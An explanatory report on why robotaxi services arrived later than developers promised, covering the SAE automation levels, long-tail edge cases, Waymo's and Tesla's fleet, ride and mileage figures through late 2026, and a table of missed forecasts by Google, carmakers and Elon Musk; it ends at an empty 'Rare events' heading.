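# Why robotaxi services have taken so long: development timelines and the unsolved technical obstacles

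## What is a robotaxi, and what does "fully driverless" mean?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software drives. Passengers order it through an app, and in the most advanced services nobody sits behind the wheel. Commercial work on the idea goes back to 2009, when Google began the self-driving car project that became Waymo, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). By December 2026, people in some American and Chinese cities could buy driverless rides, but only within bounded areas and years later than developers had expected.

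Waymo now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Tesla, the electric-car maker, sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving and also runs a robotaxi service. Zoox is Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary. Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Pony.ai and WeRide are Chinese companies that specialise in automated driving. Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, also come up often in the history but have since closed.

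### The driving task in four steps

Driving software must repeatedly sense its surroundings, recognise what is in them, predict what other road users will do, and choose a path. In a safety report for the general public, Waymo (2020) presents roughly the same list as questions that human drivers also answer, from "Where am I?" to "What should I do?"

In countries that drive on the right, a car making an unprotected left turn at a traffic light has a green light but no green arrow, so it has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic and cross. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* quotes the Waymo engineer Nathaniel Fairfield, who ranks this among the trickiest manoeuvres in driving because "understanding people is hard."

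A robotaxi must first sense its surroundings. Waymo's cars do this with cameras, radar and lidar, a device that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. The cameras register colour, which the software needs for traffic lights, and radar keeps working in rain and fog. In 2020 Waymo said its sensors had a range of up to 300 metres. An oncoming car at 40 miles per hour takes about 17 seconds to cover that distance, which is plenty of time for a turn unless a bus or hill blocks the view. The software also has to locate its own car, which Waymo's does by matching live sensor readings to a detailed map that the company made of the area beforehand.

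Recognition (engineers call it perception) turns those readings into a list of objects, with the type, position, speed and heading of each moving object. At this junction the list might include a green light, an oncoming car in the right-turn lane and a pedestrian near the far crossing.

The software then predicts several paths that each moving object might take in the next few seconds. The oncoming car will probably turn right, since it is in the right-turn lane. The pedestrian may or may not step off the kerb.

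Finally, the planner chooses a path and a speed, which determine whether the car goes now, creeps forward, or waits. The whole cycle repeats a moment later, as the scene changes.

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making a left turn of this kind in San Francisco while another car came towards it at about 40 mph, in a lane for buses and right turns only with a 25-mph speed limit. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the software predicted that the speeding car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard mid-turn. The other car went straight instead and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. The crash injured two people, according to Shepardson's *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*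 (2022).

Cruise had an interest in making this look like a freak event. It stressed that the police put most of the blame on the other driver and that its cars had made more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns with only one such incident. But the regulator also traced the fault to software that could "incorrectly predict" an oncoming vehicle's path. The car made a reasonable but wrong prediction about what the other driver would do, and nothing in the filing suggests that it failed to see anything.

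The four steps need not be four separate programs. Early systems consisted of separate modules, and programmers decided by hand what each would pass to the next. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Tesla and the startup Wayve moved to end-to-end models, in which a single neural network learns to turn sensor data into a planned path. Waymo's design falls between the two. It trains a few large components jointly, so that training on an error in the final path also adjusts the earlier components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a separate onboard layer that checks the path the model produces. The choice of design matters most when something goes wrong. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the old modular approach was "so much easier to debug".

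### The SAE levels, and who handles the unexpected

Engineers, regulators and journalists mostly describe automated driving with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale, *J3016* (2021), sorts driving systems by how they divide the work between software and a human.

| Level | What the software does | Who watches the road | Who steps in when the software cannot go on |
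|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Human driver | Human driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Human driver | Human driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3 | All the driving, within stated limits | Software | A human, on request |
| 4 | All the driving, within stated limits | Software | Software |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a typical human driver could manage | Software | Software |

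Robotaxi companies aim for Level 4. According to NHTSA, no vehicle on sale to consumers offers Level 4 or Level 5.

Level 2 and Level 4 cars can seem the same to a passenger. Both steer, brake and keep their lane, perhaps for an hour at a time. They differ when something happens that the software cannot handle. At Level 2, the human driver has to notice, possibly without any warning, because the system may not register that anything is wrong. In SAE International's *SAE revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee behind the scale, gives the example of something falling off the truck ahead. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch for problems. The software must detect when it cannot cope and bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a "minimal risk condition". The car may stop at the roadside or in its current lane.

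Software has to be more reliable when there is no driver to catch its mistakes. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every thousand miles. It could still be pleasant to use on a long trip if an attentive driver catches the mistakes, but it would be too dangerous to run without one. So a smooth ride in a Level 2 car, even a very long one, is weak evidence that the same software is nearly ready for Level 4.

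Level 3 looks like a natural halfway house, and Waymo tried it. In 2012 it tested a system that drove in a single freeway lane and relied on a human to take over at a moment's notice. The people in the tests trusted the system too much and stopped watching the road carefully enough to take over safely. Waymo calls this the "handoff problem" and gives it as an important reason for going straight to cars that need no driver. It has since called the attempt to grow a driver-assistance system into full autonomy a "false summit", which Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reads as a jab at Tesla. (Waymo competes with Tesla, so it would say that. The 2012 experience is still a real argument.)

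An SAE level describes the role for which the manufacturer designed the system, not how well the system performs that role. Level 4 is not an achievement in itself, since by SAE's definitions driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. A robotaxi is harder because it has to be Level 4 on open streets shared with other road users.

### Where the car may drive, and who may help it

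To understand what a Level 4 system can do, one therefore needs to know its operating domain (formally, its "operational design domain"), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is designed to drive. The domain might be a military base in daylight at up to 25 miles per hour, an example SAE gives, or most of a city's streets, day and night. If conditions move outside the domain during a trip, for example because a snowstorm begins, a Level 4 car has to recognise this and stop safely.

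The service area is the territory in which a robotaxi accepts rides. Waymo's passengers cannot choose a destination outside it, and the software will not plan a route that leaves the territory Waymo has mapped. A freeway may run through a service area and still lie outside the operating domain, in which case the car takes slower streets. The map is also an unreliable guide to the software's abilities, since SAE International points out that companies may limit a domain for business reasons, such as revenue or risk tolerance.

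Companies first test their cars with a safety driver, who sits in the car to take over when the software makes a mistake. Driverless operation begins when the company removes that person. SAE defines it as operation in which nobody on board is a driver or has to be ready to become one. The industry also calls this "rider-only" service, and Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean much the same thing.

"Fully driverless" describes who is in the car. It does not mean that the car can go anywhere, which would be Level 5, or that no human is involved. When a robotaxi cannot determine what to do, it can call on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere views its camera feeds and gives it information or advice. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the remote assistant sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

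SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Wendling describes a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If a person in the operations centre sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the system is Level 4. If the person steers the car with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the system is Level 3. The driver's seat is empty in both cases, so a bystander could not tell them apart. SAE discourages the word "autonomous" partly because it obscures how much a vehicle depends on outside help.

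### Edge cases and the long tail

Situations that a car's software interprets with low confidence, or with high confidence but wrongly, are usually called edge cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman draws on some 30 years of work on self-driving safety to argue that an edge case is any situation missing from, or scarce in, the system's training data, even if people find it ordinary. In everyday use, the term suggests something freakish. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which is ordinary on a building site, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

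An edge case can consist entirely of familiar objects. Koopman's example uses a stop sign, a pole and a person, all of which appear many times in any decent training set.

If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and drive on. If the pole is loose and the person is holding it up, that person is a road worker controlling traffic, and the car should stop and wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow".

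Software could correctly identify the sign, the pole and the person in both scenes and still respond wrongly to the second, stopping briefly as it would at any stop sign and then driving into the roadworks. The essential difference is whether the pole is planted in the ground. The worker's high-visibility clothing or the construction site may also help software tell the scenes apart, but the site may be round a corner. A detailed map of permanent signs would help too, where one exists and is correct.

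Ordinary things combine in an enormous number of ways, producing the long tail, a very large number of situations that are each rare but together frequent enough to matter. The name comes from the shape of a graph in which common situations form a hump and rare ones trail off to one side. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complain that people in the field use the term without clearly defining it. They also point out that the problem affects prediction and planning as much as perception, so better perception alone would not solve it. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of recordings published by Waymo's researchers, shows what developers put in this category. It contains 4,021 clips, about 12 hours of driving in all, of scenarios that occur less than 0.03% of the time.

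## How far have driverless services got by the end of 2026?

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary way to cross town in parts of San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, but driverless cars account for a very small share of driving nationwide.

### Waymo

Waymo is the largest American operator. It was running in 15 US cities at the end of October and planned to open in 15 more next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

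Other counts range from 13 to 15, partly because people count different things. The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), a blog post relaying Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet, gives 13 metropolitan areas in its first sentence and lists 14 in its table, then puts the number at 15 if San José is counted separately from San Francisco. Counts of 14 metropolitan areas and 15 cities therefore probably cover the same territory.

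A city can also be counted before most of its residents can get a ride. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported at the start of September that Waymo was gradually giving access to people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo opened the service to everyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio on October 14, according to its *From the road* (2026).

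The breakdown for September 1 looks like this:

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
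| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

Three of the 15 cities, San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, have about half the service territory and more than two thirds of the cars. A typical new city has 50 or 60 square miles of territory and a few dozen cars.

The areas in the table add up to about 1,590 square miles. In late October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 more, which brings the total to roughly 1,840 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The Los Angeles area now runs down the coast to Torrance, San Diego's reaches north to La Jolla, and coverage on the east side of Orlando nearly doubled. The Bay Area's coverage also grew, and Nashville's grew to about 80 square miles (Williams, *Waymo service expands to Green Hills, among other areas*).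 The total includes freeways that Waymo's passengers cannot currently use, because California barred its cars from them in November and the company restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The blog puts the fleet at at least 3,800 cars. One of Waymo's software recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, though that may include cars Waymo uses only for testing. These recalls are formal US safety defect filings whose remedy is a software change or a limit on where the cars may drive.

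Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 across the six metropolitan areas it then served, according to Hong. For later months, the best numbers come from California, where the Public Utilities Commission publishes ride data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week.

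The national estimate in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* is probably too high. It is scaled up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area, which has just under a third of the cars. According to Hubbard, all of California had 4.08 million rides from July to September, or 1.36 million a month, so the 1.4 million seems to be a statewide figure mistaken for a local one. California has a little over 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 or so cars. If the cars in other states were as busy as those in California, Waymo would have given roughly 640,000 rides a week nationwide in September. Newer cities are likely to be quieter, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

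Published figures for Waymo's mileage are hard to reconcile. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites a Waymo figure of over 200 million autonomous miles as of August. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reports that the company had passed 300 million by late October. But Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), which is too slow to add 100 million between August and October. Either the August figure was already well out of date, or the 300 million includes miles with a safety driver on board. It is therefore safer to say only that Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles.

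Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September. Scaling that up by the state's share of the fleet gives about 60 million miles nationwide, which supports the quarterly rate.

Nearly half of those Californian miles (47.9%) had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including a fleet that has grown faster than demand and cars getting into position for new territory, and says the data cannot settle which is right. For passengers, then, Waymo's mileage overstates the amount of service by a factor of almost two. (For safety statistics an empty mile still counts, since an empty car can hit someone.)

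### Tesla

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a human monitor on board. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision, in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that by early September most of Tesla's operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area had no monitor in the car. James lists Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as the cities with unsupervised service. In the Bay Area, California's permit rules still required a monitor.

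Tesla's fleet has grown quickly. Kothari cites a count of more than 1,300 vehicles by Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies on crowd-sourced and public data. Some of them are Cybercabs, two-door cars with no pedals or steering wheel, which in early December operated only in Austin and Dallas. Tesla's service area in Houston is about 250 square miles, five times the size of Waymo's service area there in September.

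Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than one million on September 3. On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether this total includes supervised driving or testing done before paid rides began.

The 10 million miles could all be unsupervised, but they could also be mostly supervised, which would make them much weaker evidence that the cars can do without a human. Between late July and September 3, the unsupervised total grew by 17% to 19% a week. If it had kept growing that fast, it would have reached 8 to 10 million by December 2. Tesla said only that weekly growth was in double digits, and at 10% a week the total would have been about 3.4 million. The fleet was large enough for the higher total, since 1,300 cars could cover nine million miles in three months by averaging under 80 miles a day each. Tesla's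 last figure with a clear meaning is one million unsupervised miles.

Kothari observes that Tesla's early growth looks much faster than that of Waymo, which took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles. However, Tesla started late, after others had shown that driverless services were possible. Waymo now drives 10 million miles in under three weeks.

### Zoox, China, the Gulf and Europe

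The other operators' figures here date from late 2025, and their fleets have very likely grown since.

Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began taking riders from a waiting list in San Francisco that November. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. The rides were free at first, so Zoox was not yet a robotaxi service by the strict definition.

China's largest service, Baidu's Apollo Go, was about the size of Waymo's in 2025. Baidu reported that Apollo Go gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter and more than 250,000 in its best week that October. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, an average of about 290,000 a week. Baidu also claimed a presence in 22 cities, but that count included cities where it was still testing. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and aimed to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide had nearly 750 robotaxis.

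WeRide and Uber began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. Europe is further behind. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company plans to start by mapping streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. Waymo also intends to open in London and Tokyo, but at the end of October it served only American cities.

### The share of American driving

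Waymo drives 50 million miles a quarter, or about 200 million a year. All vehicles on American roads together drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

200 million ÷ 3.3 trillion ≈ 0.00006, or 0.006%

That is about one mile in every 16,500. The higher estimate of 60 million miles a quarter would raise Waymo's share to 0.007%. Adding Tesla's 10 million miles, supervised and unsupervised, would barely change the figure, since they equal a twentieth of what Waymo drives in a year.

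The share of territory is larger. Waymo's 1,840 square miles are about 1.8% of the roughly 104,000 square miles of the United States that the Census Bureau classed as urban in 2020. If Tesla's service area in each of the six cities where it runs unsupervised were as big as the one in Houston, and none overlapped with Waymo's (in fact several must), the two companies would still cover only a little over 3% of urban land.

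So the share of the country's urban land that driverless cars serve is far larger than the share of its driving that they do. This is partly because a company can open a territory with only a few dozen cars, as in Denver or Tampa, and partly because a good deal of American driving happens outside cities or on freeways. A map of service areas is therefore a poor guide to how much driving the software does, and the gap could widen, because permission to operate is growing faster than service. In August California's regulator allowed Waymo to expand its territory to 18 counties. The number of census tracts in Waymo's filing then more than tripled, to 6,298, but Hubbard reads that as a statement of intent, since the public version of the filing does not show where rides took place.

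### How fast the services are growing

Driverless services are growing, though their share is only 0.006%. Waymo said in 2020 that it had driven its first 10 million autonomous miles in ten years and the next 10 million in one, but nearly all of those miles had a safety driver, so its driverless total was still close to zero. The first three totals below come from Waymo's own safety publications, and the last is the August figure that Kothari and James both cite.

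| Date | Waymo's driverless miles to date |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 65,000 |
| January 2023 | 1 million |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million |
| August 2026 | more than 200 million |

The total nearly quadrupled each year on average for six years, but the pace was uneven. It grew more than sevenfold a year between the start of 2023 and the start of 2025, and a little more than doubled each year after that. Some slowing in percentage growth is inevitable as the total gets bigger.

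The number of rides grew similarly. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. When it published that figure, its lifetime total had just passed 20 million, so about three quarters of its rides had taken place within the previous 14 months.

Growth in California, which has more than half of Waymo's cars, has since been slower. Rides in September 2026 were up 50% on a year earlier, which is fast for a transport business but far short of tripling. Most of that gain came before the summer. Weekly rides in September were only about 8% above their April peak, and the July-to-September quarter had 3% fewer rides than the quarter before. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with an earlier pause in freeway driving, which lasted from May to late July, and that rides recovered as freeway driving resumed. If the pause did cause the dip, November's freeway ban will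 probably cause another.

Waymo is also growing by opening in new cities. In February it said its latest funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026. By the end of October it had opened in eight new metropolitan areas, which more than doubled the number it serves but was still well short of 20 additions.

How long driverless cars will stay marginal depends heavily on which of these growth rates continues. Waymo would have to grow about 165-fold to reach 1% of American driving. That would take less than five years if its mileage tripled every year, seven and a half if it doubled, and between 12 and 13 if it grew by 50%, the recent annual rate for rides in California. Each Waymo now covers between 50,000 and 65,000 miles a year, so 1% of American driving would need a fleet of roughly 600,000 cars, compared with about 4,000 today.

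## What did developers predict, and how did they explain the missed dates?

Developers expected to reach this point years ago. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was predicting dates for self-driving cars in 2012. Carmakers began making similar predictions in 2016, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given a new date almost every year since.

The table lists the main forecasts that included a date, but omits many of Musk's that repeat one another. A plus sign means that what was promised still did not exist in early December 2026, so the error is still growing.

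| Said | By whom | Forecast | Due | What existed when it fell due | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | People can experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Trial rides in Phoenix with a safety driver | 0 or 3, depending on what "experience" means |
| Sep 2012 | Brin | Self-driving cars commercially available within ten years | 2022 | Driverless taxi rides in Phoenix and San Francisco | 0 |
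| 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | A car that spares his son a driving licence, in about four years | 2019 | Tests | 1 for a ride in Phoenix, 7+ for a car to buy |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | 2021 | Small pilots | 5+ |
| 2016 | Ford | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, in volume | 2021 | Tests | Abandoned in 2022 |
| 2018 | GM | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, in volume | 2019 | Tests | Abandoned in 2024 |
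| Jun 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in under two years | 2018 | Driver assistance | 8+ |
| May 2017 | Musk | Drivers can sleep at the wheel in about two years | 2019 | Driver assistance | 7+ |
| Apr 2019 | Musk | Tesla robotaxis in some places | 2020 | Driver assistance | 4.5 with a monitor on board, 5 without |
| Apr 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Driver assistance | 6+ |
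| 2020 to 2023 | Musk | Full autonomy, or better-than-human driving, by the end of the year (said every year) | 2020 to 2023 | Driver assistance | 3+ to 6+ |
| Jan 2025 | Musk | A paid unsupervised service in Austin | Jun 2025 | A paid service with a monitor on board | 0.6 |
| Jul 2025 | Musk | Autonomous rides for half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin and the Bay Area, with staff on board | 1+ |
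| Jan 2026 | Musk | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Eight cities in early December | Due in four weeks |
| Dec 2026 | Musk | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | 2027 | | Open |

Of the forecasts that have fallen due, only Brin's ten-year one clearly came true, and even that depends on a fairly kind reading.

### Google's early forecasts

Brin made both forecasts on September 25, 2012, when California's governor visited Google to sign a bill letting companies test self-driving cars with a licensed person at the wheel. He said people could "count on one hand" the years until they could experience the technology, according to Mountain View Voice (2012), a local newspaper. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported for the Associated Press that Brin predicted the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

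At the time Google had a dozen cars, which by the company's count had driven themselves more than 300,000 miles without an accident, but a human had to take over in construction zones. Brin told the audience that the fleet had gone only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by the driver, which he called "not good enough".

One such intervention every 50,000 miles was too many for a driverless service. At that rate, the 50 million miles that Waymo now drives each quarter would require about 1,000 interventions, or 11 a day, with nobody in the car to make them. Brin had a fair idea of how much the cars still had to improve, but he underestimated how long it would take.

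By 2017 Waymo was giving selected members of the public in Phoenix trial rides with a safety driver on board, which on a generous reading counts as "experiencing" a self-driving car. Rides with nobody at the wheel opened to the public in October 2020, according to *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024). That was about three years after Brin's shorter date and two years before the longer one. In early 2022 anyone in Phoenix could hail a driverless minivan, according to The Drive's *Where Are All the Robotaxis We Were Promised?* (2022), and Cruise had just opened a small service in San Francisco.

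Brin's prediction of a decade was about right for taxi rides in parts of two cities. But he may have meant cars that people could own, since he also said that Google would work with carmakers and had no plans to build cars itself. No carmaker sells a car in the US that drives itself without a human fallback.

In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, called the driver the "least reliable part of the car". MyJoyOnline reported that he also told the audience his eldest son, then 11, was due to take his driving test in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". That October, a journalist asked when people might be able to buy a driverless car. Urmson indicated about four years, according to Fortune (2015), and described sparing his son a licence as "my goal".

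Urmson had stated a goal, which is not quite a forecast, and his wording left him some room. But he had tied the goal to the birthday when his son would be old enough for a licence. By the autumn of 2019, when his son reached that age, no driverless car was on sale and no driverless service was open to the public.

### The carmakers' dates

Fortune's article on Urmson mentioned that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was at least a decade away. Several of their companies later gave up this cautious view, though it has been right so far for cars that private buyers can own.

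Rinehart lists several developers' predictions. Baidu said in 2015 that it would offer self-driving cars to Chinese consumers by 2020, and Toyota and Honda named the same year. Ford announced a driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals for 2021, and GM announced one for 2019. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that most rides on its platform would be in fully autonomous vehicles "within five years".

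Some of these predictions are much easier to check than others. Ford and GM said their cars would have no steering wheel, and they plainly missed their dates. "Self-driving" is harder to judge because it can be defined more loosely. In 2021 Honda leased out about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan, which could drive themselves in slow motorway traffic. Under the loosest definition, Honda was only a year late.

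Why did the dates move closer? It can't have been because the cars had shown they were ready, since nobody was running a driverless service for the public between 2016 and 2018. Competition seems the likelier cause. Rinehart describes a rush in which even BMW and Daimler, old rivals, pooled their work, while Ford and Volkswagen put money into Argo AI. A chief executive who still said "ten years or more" in 2017 would have been telling investors that the company meant to sit out the race. (This is an inference from the timing. None of the companies has said so.)

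### Musk's yearly forecasts

Between 2014 and 2018, Musk cut his estimate of the wait for full autonomy from nine years to about one, and it stayed around there through 2023. In October 2014 he said that in 2023 people would be able to get into a car, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. A year later he put full autonomy about three years away, and by December 2015 he had cut that to two. In November 2018 he expected it the following year, and from 2019 to 2023 he repeatedly forecast some version of it for the end of the same year.

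In 2015 Elon Musk told Fortune that autonomous driving was "a much easier problem than people think it is", a remark Rinehart quotes, and in June 2016 he called it basically solved. That October he promised a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York, without anyone touching the controls, by the end of 2017. In February 2018 he promised a coast-to-coast drive within "six months at the outside", according to the timeline in Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Tesla missed both dates.

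Musk had some idea of what the job required. In May 2017 he explained that software that worked 99.9% of the time was not good enough, because nobody should fall asleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. (Andrej Karpathy, who later ran Tesla's AI team, calls improving reliability beyond that point the "march of nines".) Musk then estimated that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

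Musk made the best-known promise at an investor event on April 22, 2019. He said he was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis in some places in 2020, and that there would be "more than one million robotaxis on the road", according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019). Owners would add their cars to a Tesla ride network, which would keep 20% to 30% of the revenue, and each car would make a gross profit of about $30,000 a year. Musk said "we just randomly threw some numbers on there" about some of his figures.

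Musk promised a million Teslas "fully capable of driving themselves" by the middle of 2020, according to a Bloomberg story from the time, carried by Transport Topics as *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla's Costly New Calling*. Tesla was already selling cars in large numbers with what it said was the necessary hardware, but the promise was that the cars would be able to drive themselves, and no Tesla could do that in 2020. Tesla's robotaxi fleet had about 1,300 cars in December 2026, or one for every 770 that Musk promised.

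Tesla needed good news that spring. Reisinger (2019), in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event*, wrote that the event came amid growing doubts about whether Tesla could hit its production goals and stop losing money. Within two weeks of the event, it was raising more than $2 billion from investors. The promise didn't obviously help the share price, which fell afterward.

Tesla's forecasts were also part of a sales pitch. Since 2016 the company had offered buyers "Full Self-Driving Capability" while instructing them to keep their hands on the wheel, as Deccan Chronicle (2019) noted. By 2022 the package cost $12,000, and its value to a buyer depended almost entirely on when the software would stop needing supervision.

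In 2025 Musk made a narrower promise and came much closer to keeping it. On an earnings call in January, he announced that unsupervised driving would launch in Austin by June, Fortune (2025) reported. The paid service opened on time, on June 22, but with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat. In September he said the employee should be gone by the end of the year. Tesla's safety statistics for the driverless service begin on January 22, 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting. Tesla therefore seems to have missed the year-end target by about three weeks, at least for the first few cars.

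He was far less accurate about how quickly the service would spread. In July 2025 he said that it would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the service was then four weeks old and had about a dozen cars in one city. In January 2026 he forecast fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the country by the end of 2026, including dozens of major cities. The Chinese report counts eight cities in early December, all in Texas and Florida. Even if Tesla served everyone in those cities' metropolitan areas, which it is far from doing, it would reach about 34 million people, or a tenth of the US population.

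On December 3, 2026, Musk told shareholders that he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", as reported by Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. His record suggests much lower odds. He has forecast general autonomy for 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025, and it did not arrive in any of those eight years. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to turn a track record into a probability, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results:

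(0 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 10%

This is unfair to Tesla in one respect, because the company had no driverless service in any of those years and now offers driverless rides in eight cities. But it is also too generous, because Musk's earlier forecasts mostly concerned American roads, while "everywhere on Earth" includes icy mountain passes, Mumbai at rush hour and every country whose law requires a driver. Minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Musk said that Tesla had to be careful about expansion.

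### Forecasts that nobody can check

Many of Musk's other forecasts are hard to judge as right or wrong. In February 2019 he said that full self-driving would be "feature complete" that year, and in July 2020 that Tesla would soon have the "basic functionality" for Level 5. A program can have every feature and still be too unreliable to use without a driver. The new forecast is also hard to judge, because Tesla could say that its software "works" in a country where no customer may use it unsupervised.

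In a single answer in July 2025, Musk said that Tesla would "technically be able" to reach half the population, assuming regulatory approval, and that the service would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate". He also said that the company was being very cautious. Because he had included these qualifications, he could point to the regulators or to Tesla's caution when the service didn't spread quickly.

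Vagueness has also helped Tesla in court. Its investors sued in 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them about the timetable for self-driving. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "puffery", meaning optimism too vague for an investor to rely on.

Waymo's recent forecasts are easier to check. Its target of more than 20 new cities in 2026 had a number and a date, so outsiders can see that Waymo got less than halfway there in ten months. It will very likely miss the target, but the forecast was off by a factor of two or three, compared with several hundred for the forecast of a million robotaxis.

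### The reasons developers gave

Developers have explained the delay in several different ways, and some have changed their explanation more than once.

| Date | Who | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2018 | John Krafcik, Waymo | Self-driving cars may never manage all conditions without help | Rare events, sensors |
| Apr 2019 | Jim Hackett, Ford | The industry overestimated how soon the cars would arrive, because the problem is so complex | Rare events |
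| Jul 2021 | Musk | General self-driving requires solving much of real-world AI | Rare events |
| Oct 2022 | Jim Farley, Ford | Profitable driverless cars at scale are a long way off | Cost |
| Jul 2024 | GM | Regulators might not approve a vehicle without normal controls | Regulation |
| Dec 2024 | GM | Growing the business would take too much time and money, against more competition | Cost |
| Jan 2025 | Musk | Older Teslas need a new computer | Computing |
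| Jul 2025 | Musk | Tesla is waiting for approval and being careful | Regulation |
| Jan 2026 | Musk | Reality has a long tail, so the software needs about 10 billion miles of training data | Rare events |
| Jul 2026 | Lars Moravy, Tesla | The rules differ from city to city | Regulation |

#### Rare events

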